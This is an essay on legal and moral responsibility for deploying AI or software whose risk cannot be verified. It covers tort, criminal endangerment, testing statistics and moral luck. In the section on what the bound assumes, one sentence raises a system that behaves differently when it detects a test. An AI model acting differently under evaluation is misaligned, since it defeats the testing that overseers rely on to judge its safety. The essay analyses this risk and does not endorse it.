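# Responsibility for deploying a system that cannot be verified, whether or not harm follows

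## Fault, harm and what makes a system unverifiable

A system is unverifiable when no available test or proof can show that its rate of dangerous behaviour is below an agreed limit. Companies and governments sometimes deploy such systems anyway, either using them or making them available to others. There are two broad ways to hold them responsible. Outcome-based liability arises only after harm has occurred, as in most compensation law. Conduct-based liability arises from the act itself, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Reckless-driving laws and the rule against selling unapproved medicines are examples.

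Suppose a developer releases a software system to the public. Each use carries a small probability of an accident that would kill a great many people, and nobody, including the developer, knows how small. No accident has happened yet. The options open to a worried neighbour, a prosecutor or a regulator depend on whether the rule they rely on requires harm and whether it requires fault (intention, knowledge, recklessness or negligence). A rule may require both, only harm, only fault, or neither.

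| Rule | Fault needed? | Harm needed? | Tuesday: nobody hurt | Later: many people dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Yes | Yes | No claim for damages | The developer pays if its lack of reasonable care caused the deaths |
| Civil strict liability | No | Yes | No claim for damages | The developer pays if a defect caused the deaths, however careful it was |
| Endangerment offence | Yes | No | A crime, if the developer consciously disregarded a substantial risk | The same crime, and possibly a homicide charge |
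| Breach of a licensing rule | Often not | No | An offence, if the developer had no permission | The same offence, which may also help the victims' civil claims |

### The developer under each rule

If a system that cannot be verified harms nobody, nobody can sue its developer in negligence, even if deploying it was careless. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied that principle in Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating Co (2007). Employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers had developed pleural plaques, symptomless marks on the lining of the lungs. Litigation Letter's *Pleural plaques* reports that the judges unanimously refused compensation because a negligence claim needs proof of damage, and neither the risk of future illness nor anxiety about it qualifies. People whom the developer has only exposed to risk have a weaker claim than those workers,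 because they don't have even a symptomless physical change.

US federal courts reach a similar result on constitutional grounds. In TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez (2021), a credit agency had flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and had sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Supreme Court let those 1,853 claim damages for the agency's careless procedures, but not the other 6,332, whose files had never left the company. The majority compared those 6,332 to a woman who drives home ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely, which is ordinarily "cause for celebration, not a lawsuit". Four justices dissented, including Justice Thomas, who argued that Congress had already decided that such conduct deserved redress. The majority still allowed a person at risk to seek an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct, before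 any harm occurs if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". The developer's neighbours would have to show that their risk meets this standard, even though nobody knows the probability of harm.

Strict civil liability requires damage but not proof of fault. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It covers death, personal injury, harm to property, and the loss of data that the victim does not use professionally. A deployment that causes no such damage gives no one a claim under the directive. After a catastrophe, the victims must prove a defect, their damage and the link between the two, but not carelessness. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the link, a court must presume it once the victims show that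 it is likely, though the developer may rebut the presumption.

An endangerment offence is a crime of creating a danger to others, even if nobody is hurt. Under the New York State Senate's *Reckless endangerment in the second degree* (2014), a person who "recklessly engages in conduct which creates a substantial risk of serious physical injury" is guilty of a misdemeanour. A prosecutor could bring that charge the day after the developer deploys the system. For the graver version of the offence, jury instructions from the New York Courts require a grave risk of death and also "depraved indifference to human life", which the size of the risk cannot establish by itself. If people die, the Model Penal Code, a template for American state legislatures that Open Casebook excerpts, classes a reckless killing as manslaughter and a negligent one as negligent homicide. The charge therefore depends on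 whether anyone dies, although the developer's decision is the same in either case. Philosophers discuss this puzzle as moral luck.

A licensing rule forbids an activity until an authority permits it. Whether a developer has broken the rule depends on whether it had permission when it acted, not on whether harm followed. Many such rules require no fault. The Model Penal Code accepts no-fault offences in statutes outside the Code where the legislature plainly intended them, but reduces them to "violations", its lowest grade, unless the prosecutor proves at least negligence. A breach can also matter in civil court. Under the European Union directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it fails mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage in question. However, public authorities are mostly responsible for enforcement before harm occurs. The majority in *TransUnion*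 held that pursuing breaches that injured nobody is a matter for the executive branch, not private plaintiffs.

### Three meanings of "cannot be verified"

A system that could have been tested but was not is unverified, though people sometimes call it unverifiable. After an accident, a claimant would offer the developer's failure to test it as ordinary evidence of negligence.

In other cases suitable tests exist, but no one can run enough of them to show that the system meets the limit. The developer may then have done everything a careful company does and still be unable to say whether the system is safe enough.

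The developer may also run every test it planned and learn little, because the tests do not predict how the system will behave in use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, pointed out that a program's reliability always depends on its environment, and that engineers had no method for using a reliability figure from one environment to calculate the figure for another. Mathematical proof does not solve this problem, because it covers a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be inaccurate.

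A system can be unverifiable because of the number of tests, their relevance, or both. Simple arithmetic can settle only the question of number.

### How much a clean test record shows

Suppose a tester runs the system n times and sees no failure. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

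(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

If a system passes n tests without failing, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 3/n, because a system with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such test series. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug-safety staff apply it to side effects that no trial participant suffered, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its discussion in medicine to 1975. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same calculation for AI models. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 prompts without a harmful response, and ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

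Now suppose the agreed limit is one catastrophe per ten million uses. The tester needs n = 3 ÷ 0.0000001, or about thirty million trials without a failure. At a minute each, those trials would take 57 years on one machine, or three weeks on a thousand machines. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 47 million trials in total.

A good system can easily fail to meet this standard. If its true failure rate is one in twenty million, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing thirty million trials without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers a system at half the permitted rate and limits both the chance of rejecting a good system and the chance of accepting a bad one, which takes more trials than limiting only the chance of accepting a bad one.

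One in ten million is also a loose limit for a popular product. At a hundred million uses a day, it would allow ten catastrophes a day. Showing that the system would cause no more than one a year, on average, at that volume would take about 110 billion trials without a failure, or three years of public use. In general, to show that a system will fail no more than once, on average, in a given amount of use, the tester needs three times that amount of use without a failure.

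NASA engineers Butler and Finelli gave the argument its classic form for software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered programs such as flight controls, for which a typical requirement was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in ten billion hours. Testing one unit until it failed would take 1,141,550 years on average, and testing ten thousand units at once until the first failure would take 114 years. Showing with 95% confidence that the software meets the requirement would take three times as long, even if no failures occurred during testing.

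Butler and Finelli then examined two ways around the problem. One is to test the program, repair each fault and extrapolate from the improvement. On published data for one small program, the trend reached the target only after 23 repairs, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If the versions fail independently, the calculated chance of a wrong majority is very low. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, with 27 versions and a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that coincident failures are rare enough requires the same impossible amount of testing.

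Their result has an exception that bears on the Monday release. Flight software is so hard to test because it handles about ten inputs every second for the whole flight. For a system that acts once a month and takes a tenth of a second to test, the same requirement would need only 16 days of testing. Testers may therefore be able to show that software meets a numerical limit if they can copy it easily and run it faster than its users do. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all. A system without such a measurement is not necessarily dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini cite American telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

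### What the bound assumes

The formula treats the trials as independent. But testers often write many variations of one scenario, and a system that handles one variation will probably handle the rest. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so thirty million trials provide about as much information as nine million independent ones.

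The failure rate must also stay the same, and it may not if the developer changes the system. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, so confidence in a repaired version has to come from running it again. The tester must also recognise failures when they occur. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns readers of drug trials to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for adverse effects before reporting none.

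The most demanding assumption is that test conditions resemble real use. Kaur shows that without it, a system can pass every test even though nearly every real use does harm. This can happen when all the harm occurs in one kind of situation that is very rare in the tests and very common in deployment, and adding more tests of the same sort hardly helps. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* develops a partial remedy, which is to sort the tests into classes and weight each class by its modelled frequency in operation. This corrects the proportions among known situations, but it cannot add situations that nobody has thought of, and it gives little protection if the system behaves differently when it detects a test.

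### Known and unknown risks

A risk is known when the developer knows of a way the system can do harm and has grounds for judging how likely that harm is. A risk can be unknown because nobody has thought of the hazard, or because people recognise the hazard but cannot estimate its probability. The Monday developer knows that its system might kill people but doesn't know how likely that is. The outcome of several legal tests depends on which of these situations the defendant is in.

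Recklessness requires awareness of the risk. Under the Model Penal Code, a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", while a negligent person "should be aware" of one. A hazard that nobody at the company thought of cannot support a charge of recklessness, though it can support a finding of negligence if a reasonable developer would have noticed it. For recklessness, the risk must also be unjustifiable. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* explains that a person may create even a substantial risk for a proper purpose without being reckless, as a surgeon does. A developer would cite the benefits of its product as justification.

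It is harder to say whether the Monday developer's risk is "substantial". The code sets no numerical threshold, so a court might find one chance in a million of killing ten thousand people substantial because of the deaths, or insubstantial because of the odds. In this case the court would not know the odds. After a million trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is three in a million. That limit is not an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero, so a prosecutor with no other evidence has not proved a substantial risk.

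Ignorance can help the developer in a civil case as well. The European Union directive exempts a manufacturer from liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A developer whose system no test could have exposed might have that defence. The defence is weaker for a company that keeps control of its product through updates, because the directive then also takes account of what became discoverable while the company had control. The victims could also argue, in negligence, that the decision to release a system with an unmeasured chance of mass death was itself careless, however well the developer had tested the system.

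Under a licensing rule, the developer has to prove that the system is safe. The same million clean trials cannot show that the rate is below one in ten million, so the authority refuses permission, and a developer that releases the system anyway commits the offence. In the endangerment case, the burden is on the prosecutor, who cannot prove danger with the same evidence.

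## Two reckless drivers, one of whom kills

Two people drink at the same party, drive home at the same speed and pay equally little attention to the road. One hits and kills a child who runs in front of the car, while the other meets nobody on the way. Under the Model Penal Code, the driver who kills the child commits manslaughter, a second-degree felony, while the other commits at most reckless endangerment, a misdemeanour. Robinson (2003) notes in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness* that their conduct and state of mind may be identical, and that only the death changes the grade of the offence.

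Whether that difference is fair affects when a court could judge the developer of an unverifiable system. If causing a death makes a person deserve more punishment, the court has some reason to wait and see what the system does. If it doesn't, the court could judge the developer as fully on the day of release as after a catastrophe.

### Whether the drivers are equally to blame

The argument for equal blame starts from the premise that people deserve blame only for what they control. Two people can therefore deserve different blame only if they differ in something they controlled. Neither driver controlled where the child was, so they deserve the same blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the premise the Control Principle and traces the idea behind it to Kant, who held that a good will keeps its full worth even if it achieves nothing.

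Most people still blame the driver who killed someone more than the one who got home safely. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this conflict famous in articles of 1976 and 1979. They called it moral luck, a term that covers any case in which people rightly judge someone for something that depends heavily on factors outside that person's control. Luck in how an action turns out is called resultant luck.

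Nagel thought that the Control Principle, applied consistently, leaves nobody to blame for anything. Luck also affects the situations people face, the characters they have and the causes of their choices. A third guest might have driven home just as drunk if his car had started. If luck in outcomes cannot affect blame, it is hard to see why these other kinds of luck can, and Nagel concluded that the area of genuine agency seems to shrink "to an extensionless point". Anyone who wants to blame the two drivers equally therefore needs a reason to exclude luck in outcomes but not the other kinds. *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (Lewis, 1989) suggests one. Someone who gives in to a temptation ends up different from someone who never met it, and acts differently, whereas hitting or missing a victim changes neither what a person is like nor how they act.

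Michael Zimmerman accepts that only the driver who killed is responsible for a death. But he distinguishes how many things a person is responsible for from how blameworthy the person is, and holds that the two drivers are equally blameworthy.

Michael Moore rejects the Control Principle and argues that causing harm adds to what a person deserves. He points out that people resent those who cause harm more than those who don't, and feel guiltier when they cause it themselves. He thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. He also thinks the principle relies on an odd sense of "luck". When a gunman aims at someone and hits, nobody would ordinarily call the death a matter of luck just because no hurricane blew the bullet off course. Luck in the ordinary sense involves something freakish, and it isn't freakish for a drunk driver to hit a pedestrian.

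Two recent arguments count against Moore. Matt Talbert observes that philosophers disagree about what causation is, and so about how much each of two assassins contributed to a death. It would be strange if the assassins became more or less blameworthy whenever someone changed their mind about causation. David Enoch compares moral judgement to judging a basketball coach's choice of who takes the last shot. The choice was sensible or foolish given the odds at the time, whether or not the ball went in.

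Even if Moore is right that the driver who kills deserves more blame, his argument doesn't excuse the driver who got home. Philosophers on both sides can therefore hold a developer responsible before any harm occurs. They disagree about whether the developer would deserve more blame if a catastrophe followed.

### What people judge when they see the outcome

Moore relies on how people react, and psychologists have tested those reactions. Fiery Cushman, in *Crime and Punishment* (2008), gave people short stories about a character whose action might injure someone else. He independently varied whether the character wanted the injury, whether she expected it and whether it happened. People's judgements of how wrong the action was depended mostly on what she wanted and expected, while their judgements of how much punishment she deserved also depended on whether anyone got hurt.

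Later experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery (2019 and 2023), described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, complicate that result. When participants compared two stories that differed only in outcome, they tended to blame both people equally. When each participant read only one story, those who read the harmful version assigned more blame, almost entirely because they judged the person more negligent, although the conduct was the same in both stories. They seem to have inferred carelessness from the harm, so the reactions Moore cites may partly reflect a mistake about the facts.

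Jurors are in the position of the participants who read one story. Robinson cites research showing that people significantly overestimate how likely an event was once it has happened. Jurors who try a developer after a catastrophe may therefore judge its decision more careless than they would have beforehand. A trial before any harm avoids that bias, but jurors may then make the opposite mistake and treat the lack of accidents as evidence that the system was safe.

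### Lewis's penalty lottery

Lewis looked for a way to defend punishing by outcome without claiming that outcomes affect guilt. He imagined two would-be murderers, Dee and Dum, who shoot at their enemies with equal malice. Dee hits and Dum misses, but they are equally wicked and dangerous. The law also cannot deter success separately from attempts, because nobody chooses separately whether to succeed.

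He then described an openly random punishment and changed it one step at a time:

1. A court convicts someone of an attempt and sentences him to draw a straw. If he exposed his victim to an 80% risk of death, eight straws in ten mean execution and the other two mean freedom.
2. An official draws the straws before the trial and keeps the result secret until the sentence.
3. The official announces the result at once.
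4. Winners get a short prison sentence, so that people take every conviction seriously.
5. Officials re-enact the crime instead of drawing straws. If the stand-in victim dies, the criminal loses.
6. The original crime serves as its own re-enactment. If the real victim died, the criminal loses.

The last case is the existing practice. Lewis claimed that none of the steps makes a significant difference to justice, so the existing practice and drawing straws are equally just. On this view Dee and Dum receive the same punishment, which is a risk equal to the one each imposed.

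Lewis wrote a debate about whether drawing straws is just. The defender says that people who face the same odds are treated equally, as when a state assigns an indivisible burden by lot. The critic replies that one guilty person dies while an equally guilty one goes free. Lewis thought the defender was winning the argument but that "truth and justice are still somehow" on the critic's side. He concluded that the practice is probably unjust, but said he did not understand why.

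A student in Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2019* (2019) objects that the same reasoning would allow a court to reverse the penalties and give the heavier one to the person who missed. Lewis's paper contains a partial answer. Reversal gives the right odds only when the victim's risk was fifty-fifty. If a driver imposed a 1% risk of death, reversing the penalties would give him a 99% chance of the heavier penalty.

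Lewis's lottery has one advantage when a system cannot be verified. In his sixth case, the court never has to measure the risk, because the criminal automatically faces the same risk as the victim did. A developer whose system has an unknown chance of killing people would face the same unknown chance of severe punishment.

But the lottery fails when the danger is a small chance of a very large harm. Suppose a driver imposes a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing one person, and a developer imposes a one-in-a-million chance of killing ten thousand. Each causes 0.01 deaths on average, but the driver has a one-in-a-hundred chance of a heavy sentence and the developer has a one-in-a-million chance. The developer's sentence would have to be ten thousand times heavier to make the expected punishments equal, and no court could impose that, so punishing by outcome is least effective for deployments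 with the largest potential harm.

Lewis's justification also fits careless people badly. Robinson explains that under the Model Penal Code, negligence that creates a real risk of death is not a crime if nobody dies, but is a third-degree felony if somebody does. In Lewis's terms this is a pure lottery, since the winners suffer nothing. But when Lewis justified subjecting offenders to a risk of punishment in return for the risk they imposed on others, he assumed that they had imposed it knowingly, which negligent people do not do.

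### Imposing a risk as a wrong in itself

In a footnote, Lewis gives the victim a right not to be harmed and a separate right not to be endangered. Dee violates both, while Dum violates only the second. If that is correct, Dum has already wronged the people he drove past, and punishing him for that does not require a lottery.

Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, in *Crime and Culpability* (2009), go further and hold that results should make no difference to punishment. In their view, a person acts culpably by releasing a risk they can no longer control, for reasons too weak to justify the risk as they see it. Someone who lights a long fuse has not yet done this if they can still put it out. On that theory, a developer that can switch off every copy of its system is in a different position from one that has published the system for anyone to download.

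John Oberdiek argues that a person put at risk has a complaint even if nothing happens to them, because the risk leaves them fewer safe options and so reduces their autonomy. A pedestrian who crosses in front of a drunk driver no longer has the option of crossing safely, whether or not she knows it. A sceptic could reply that if she reaches the other side unhurt and unaware, she has lost nothing she would notice. The Supreme Court took a similar view of damages claims in *TransUnion*.

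Defenders of a right not to be endangered limit it to unjustified risks, because a right against every risk would rule out ordinary activities. Robinson observes that anyone who builds a factory, drives to the theatre or opens an umbrella creates some risk to other people. Robinson describes how criminal law decides which risks are unjustified. The less likely the harm, the more serious it must be before the law prohibits the risk. The law also considers benefits, so using dynamite may be justified to build a hospital but not to entertain an explosives club.

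Robinson argues that an objective risk is a real, though intangible, effect on the world. If a thousand drivers pass a school at 50 miles an hour during a break and another thousand pass at 30, the faster group will injure more children. The difference exists even if a particular fast driver injures nobody. We can't make such a comparison for an unverifiable system. The developer may know how bad an accident would be and what benefits the system brings, but to weigh the two it also needs the probability of an accident, which it doesn't know.

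### The elements of reckless endangerment

Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code makes endangerment a misdemeanour. It applies to anyone who "recklessly engages in conduct which places or may place another person in danger". The danger must be of death or serious bodily injury. The Superior Court of Pennsylvania's *Com. v. Trowbridge* (1978) divides the same wording in the state's own statute into four elements:

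- **Recklessness.** The accused consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk.
- **Conduct.** Any conduct will do, which would include releasing software.
- **Causation.** The conduct is what places the other person in danger.
- **Danger.** The result is a danger to someone else of death or serious injury.

The Code's drafters wanted a general offence in place of narrow ones. According to the commentary in the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Reckless endangering in the second degree*, earlier law in most places covered specific dangers separately. Hawaii, for example, had separate provisions on spreading disease, storing explosives in populated areas and releasing dangerous animals. The state now also has a felony version for people who use "widely dangerous means", meaning those known to be capable of widespread destruction, because they threaten many more people.

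The words "may place" matter most for an unverifiable system because they seem to cover a danger that might not exist. Robinson, who reads them that way, imagines a driver who speeds past a school believing that children are playing outside, when they are all indoors. The driver endangers nobody, but on Robinson's reading he is guilty under the Code because he thought he was taking the risk. Robinson considers this a defect and would punish the driver at most for an attempt.

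Pennsylvania's court read the same words more narrowly. Mary Trowbridge had pointed her son's unloaded BB gun at two police officers. The court reversed her conviction because the offence requires actual danger, not just the appearance of it. The prosecution had argued that the gun might have been a loaded shotgun, but it had no evidence of that, and the court treated the gun as unloaded. The court contrasted her case with an earlier one in which the evidence of danger was enough because a man had pulled the trigger on a live cartridge that misfired.

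New York's highest court was stricter. According to Lexplug's *People v. Davis*, it held that pulling the trigger of a jammed gun did not create the "grave risk of death" that the felony version requires.

Deploying an unverifiable system is like pointing a gun at someone when nobody can check whether it is loaded. If "may place" covers uncertainty, pointing the gun is an offence. If the prosecutor must prove actual danger, the prosecution fails because the evidence needed to decide the question doesn't exist.

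A legislature can avoid this problem with a presumption. The second sentence of Section 211.2, which Pennsylvania left out, presumes recklessness and danger when a person knowingly points a firearm at someone, whether or not they believed it was loaded. The Vermont Supreme Court still required actual danger in a 1977 decision, which it quotes in *State v. Emilo*. But the Vermont Code's *Recklessly endangering another person* (2009) applies the presumption "whether or not the firearm actually was loaded". A similar provision for AI could presume danger when a developer releases a specified kind of system without specified evidence of safety.

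Drink-driving laws in US states make it an offence to drive with more than a set concentration of alcohol in the blood, which is 0.08% in nearly every state. The prosecutor has to prove the measurement, but doesn't have to show that this driver was reckless or that anyone was in danger.

In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Scott Murray* (2025), the Superior Court of Pennsylvania discusses a case that shows why the measurement matters. A father named Hutchins took an illegal drug, drove with his three daughters and crashed, injuring all three and another driver. The court found that his intoxication and a badly judged left turn were not sufficient evidence of reckless endangerment. The prosecution needed evidence of something more, such as aggressive weaving through traffic.

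### When the developer does not know the risk

Whether a developer can be reckless about a risk it doesn't know depends on what it doesn't know. Scott Murray picked up a gun from his bed in Philadelphia and it went off, sending a bullet into the neighbouring apartment's kitchen. The trial judge convicted him of endangerment for mishandling a deadly weapon, but the appeal court reversed the conviction in December 2025. Recklessness requires conscious disregard, which means becoming aware of a risk and then choosing to go ahead, and the prosecution had not proved that Murray did either. At most he should have known better, which is negligence. A developer that never thought of a hazard would likewise be negligent at most.

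A developer that knows its system might kill people, but not how likely that is, has a weaker defence. In *People v. Hall* (2000), the Colorado Supreme Court considered the case of Nathan Hall, a ski lift operator who skied out of control straight down a bumpy slope at Vail and killed Allen Cobb, who was below him. Nobody had calculated the chance of a death, but the court held that jurors could infer Hall was aware of the risk because he was a former racer whose coach had taught him to ski safely. A developer's internal safety reports could support the same inference, even if they didn't estimate the probability of a death.

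*Hall* also clarifies what "substantial" means. A county court dismissed the manslaughter charge because it thought Hall's skiing wasn't dangerous enough, and a district court upheld the dismissal because death was not more likely than not. The Colorado Supreme Court rejected the district court's threshold and told courts to weigh the likelihood of harm against how serious it would be. It sent the case to trial even though a detective testified that he knew of only two other fatal collisions between skiers on the mountain in eleven years. The decision helps a prosecutor whose case involves a small chance of mass death, but the prosecutor would still need some evidence of likelihood, which in Hall's case came from witnesses to how he was skiing.

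What counts as evidence depends on whose estimate of the risk matters. Lewis lists four possibilities:

- the objective chance of harm;
- the degree of belief that would be reasonable for an observer with every detail that instruments could supply;
- the degree of belief that would be reasonable for someone who knew what the offender knew;
- the offender's own degree of belief, however unreasonable.

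For an unverifiable system, nobody can establish the objective chance of harm. But a developer's staff may have written down their own estimates, and a court can ask whether those were reasonable. Robinson argues that the Model Penal Code adopts something close to the third option, because the Code refers to "the circumstances known to" the accused. If a company's engineers reasonably put the chance of a fatal accident at one in a hundred and the company releases the system anyway, the company can be reckless on that reading even if the true chance is zero. In Pennsylvania the prosecutor would also have to prove actual danger.

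This approach may let a company escape responsibility by never asking its engineers for an estimate, since asking would create evidence against it. Alexander and Ferzan's theory has the same weakness, because they think a person can be culpable only for risks he or she is aware of.

The doctrine of wilful blindness partly closes the gap. The US Supreme Court set out the doctrine's two requirements in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The company Pentalpha had copied a rival's deep fryer and hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court treated Pentalpha as if it had known of the patent.

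A developer might do something similar by cancelling a test that it expected its system to fail, or by hiding earlier failures from an outside evaluator. But a developer that ran every useful test and still could not measure the risk has not avoided learning anything, and it may not believe that an accident is highly probable. The doctrine therefore applies only to developers that chose not to find out, and only to some of them. The prosecutor also does not need it against a developer that knew of a substantial risk, because that knowledge is enough for recklessness.

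The prosecutor must also show that the risk was unjustifiable and that taking it was a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. Hall had no good reason to ski as he did, but a developer can point to the benefits for its users, and perhaps for patients or scientists who depend on the product. The prosecutor's best answer may be that the company could have kept most of those benefits while reducing the risk, for example by limiting access while it learned more. Competitors' conduct may also matter, because Robinson's own draft code exempts risks that people commonly take and that the community generally thinks lawful. If every large company releases systems it cannot verify, each could use such an exemption, unless the public came to think the practice unlawful.

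Juries may also hesitate. The Colorado Court of Appeals (2002) records that the jury at Hall's eventual trial acquitted him of reckless manslaughter and convicted him of criminally negligent homicide. On that verdict, Hall would not have been guilty of reckless endangerment if he had skied the same way and missed Cobb.

### How far crimes without harm should go

One answer to these difficulties is a new offence of deploying an unverifiable system. In *Overcriminalization* (2008), Douglas Husak argues that American legislatures create far too many crimes and should have to justify each one. He holds that a criminal law should address a serious harm or evil, punish only wrongful conduct, and reach no further than it needs to. He adds four conditions for crimes of risk. The risk must be substantial. Banning the conduct must make the harm less likely. The state must be entitled to punish someone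 who causes that harm directly and on purpose. The offender must be culpable with respect to the harm itself, not only for breaking a rule.

The proposed offence easily meets the condition about direct harm, since any state may punish mass killing. It is less certain that a ban would prevent the harm, because a company might respond by releasing the same system from another country. The culpability requirement would exclude a developer that had no reason to suspect a hazard.

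Husak's requirement of substantial risk is the hardest to meet. Butler and Finelli's arithmetic applies to ordinary software as well as to AI, so without a limit on the kind of harm, the offence would cover even a recipe app. A narrower version could require the prosecutor to prove that the developer knew of a specific way the system might kill many people, and released it without evidence that the danger was acceptably small. The prosecutor would still not have proved how likely those deaths were, so the requirement would be met only if, as in *Hall*, the size of the possible harm can make up for a low or uncertain likelihood.

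## A burst reservoir: strict liability for dangerous activities

Unlike crimes of recklessness, strict civil liability requires only that the developer's activity caused harm, whatever the developer knew. English judges set the best-known rule of this kind after a reservoir flooded a coal mine. American courts turned it into a doctrine that some legal scholars now want to apply to AI.

### The mill owners and the mine

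John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir for their mill. The site was above old mine shafts that had been imperfectly filled with soil and rubbish. The water broke through the shafts, ran along disused tunnels and flooded Thomas Fletcher's neighbouring mine. The engineer and contractor had been careless, but the mill owners had taken no part in the work and knew nothing about the shafts.

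Fletcher's claim did not fit existing law. Gerald Boston, in *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity* (1999), explains that the damage was too indirect for a claim in trespass, and that a single flood was not a nuisance. Fletcher lost in the first court to consider the point, won unanimously on appeal, and won again in the House of Lords in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). The Lords approved Mr Justice Blackburn's rule from the court below. It applies to anyone who, for their own purposes, brings onto their land something that is likely to cause damage if it gets out. The owner keeps it there "at his peril" and must pay for the damage that naturally follows from an escape. The few excuses include the victim's own fault and an act of God. Lord Cairns confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land, which later judges took to mean special uses that increase the danger to others.

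The judges had reason to worry about reservoirs, because one burst disastrously in 1864, while the dispute was in the courts. Lord Cairns, then a barrister, advised on the compensation. The House of Lords later recounted this history in *Transco v Stockport*, which Judy Legal reproduces.

Blackburn's rule assumes that the owner knows the thing will do damage if it escapes, but does not require the owner to know that an escape is likely. Rylands and Horrocks knew that water floods mines, but not that there were shafts under their reservoir. The developer of an unverifiable system may likewise know what an accident would do but not how likely one is, and under *Rylands* that ignorance is no defence.

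But if the shafts had held, Fletcher's mine would have stayed dry and he would have had nothing to sue for, although the mill owners would have taken the same risk. Likewise, a developer that releases an unverifiable system owes nothing if, by luck, no harm follows.

### What counts as abnormally dangerous

Courts in New York, New Hampshire and New Jersey rejected *Rylands* in the 1870s, but by the 1930s almost half the American jurisdictions had adopted some version of it. The American Law Institute then wrote the idea into its Restatements, which summarise judge-made law and which state courts may choose to follow. Section 519 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from 1977, makes anyone who carries on an "abnormally dangerous activity" liable for the harm it causes, even if they took the utmost care. This liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous.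 If a system is abnormally dangerous because it might help someone build a weapon, a politician libelled by its output would have to sue on other grounds.

Section 520 lists six factors for deciding whether an activity qualifies.

| Factor in section 520 | How it might apply to an unverifiable system |
|---|---|
| There is a high degree of risk of some harm | Hard to prove, because nobody can measure the failure rate |
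| The harm is likely to be great | Easier to prove if a failure could kill many people |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Plausible, since even a careful developer cannot show that the system is safe |
| The activity is not in common usage | Depends on whether the activity is using AI or building the most powerful systems |
| The activity is inappropriate to its location | Of little help with software that people use everywhere |
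| The danger outweighs the activity's value to the community | The developer would point to the benefits for its users |

In principle courts weigh all six factors, and none is essential. Boston reviewed roughly 100 decisions and found that claimants rarely won, and that the factor about reasonable care was nearly always the reason they lost. Section 520 refers to eliminating the risk, but courts usually ask whether care could reduce it to an acceptably small level, and they tend to assume that it could. They also define the activity broadly. Care cannot make a leaking petrol tank safe, but a court that treats the activity as storing petrol underground can conclude that care would have prevented the leak. According to official jury instructions from the Illinois Courts, a federal appeal court likewise refused to impose strict liability on a company that shipped the chemical acrylonitrile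 by rail through a metropolitan area.

Victims of an unverifiable system would also have to prove that no reasonable care could have made the risk acceptably small. If no test can show that the risk is below a limit, it may be just as hard to show that it stayed above that limit despite reasonable care. The accident itself would be some evidence, especially if the developer had taken every known precaution.

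Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) reduces the six factors to two. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Kenneth Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, notes that the drafters expressly dropped the activity's value to the community. A developer therefore could not avoid liability by showing that its product was useful, though it could try that defense against a criminal charge of recklessness.

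The drafters justified the common-usage condition by reciprocity. Drivers endanger one another, so no driver has a special complaint if a careful one hits him, whereas a person who keeps a tiger endangers neighbours who pose no similar danger to him. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) wants to abolish the condition because it exempts dangerous activities such as hunting, construction and piping natural gas merely for being common. He also thinks the first Restatement's drafters invented it.

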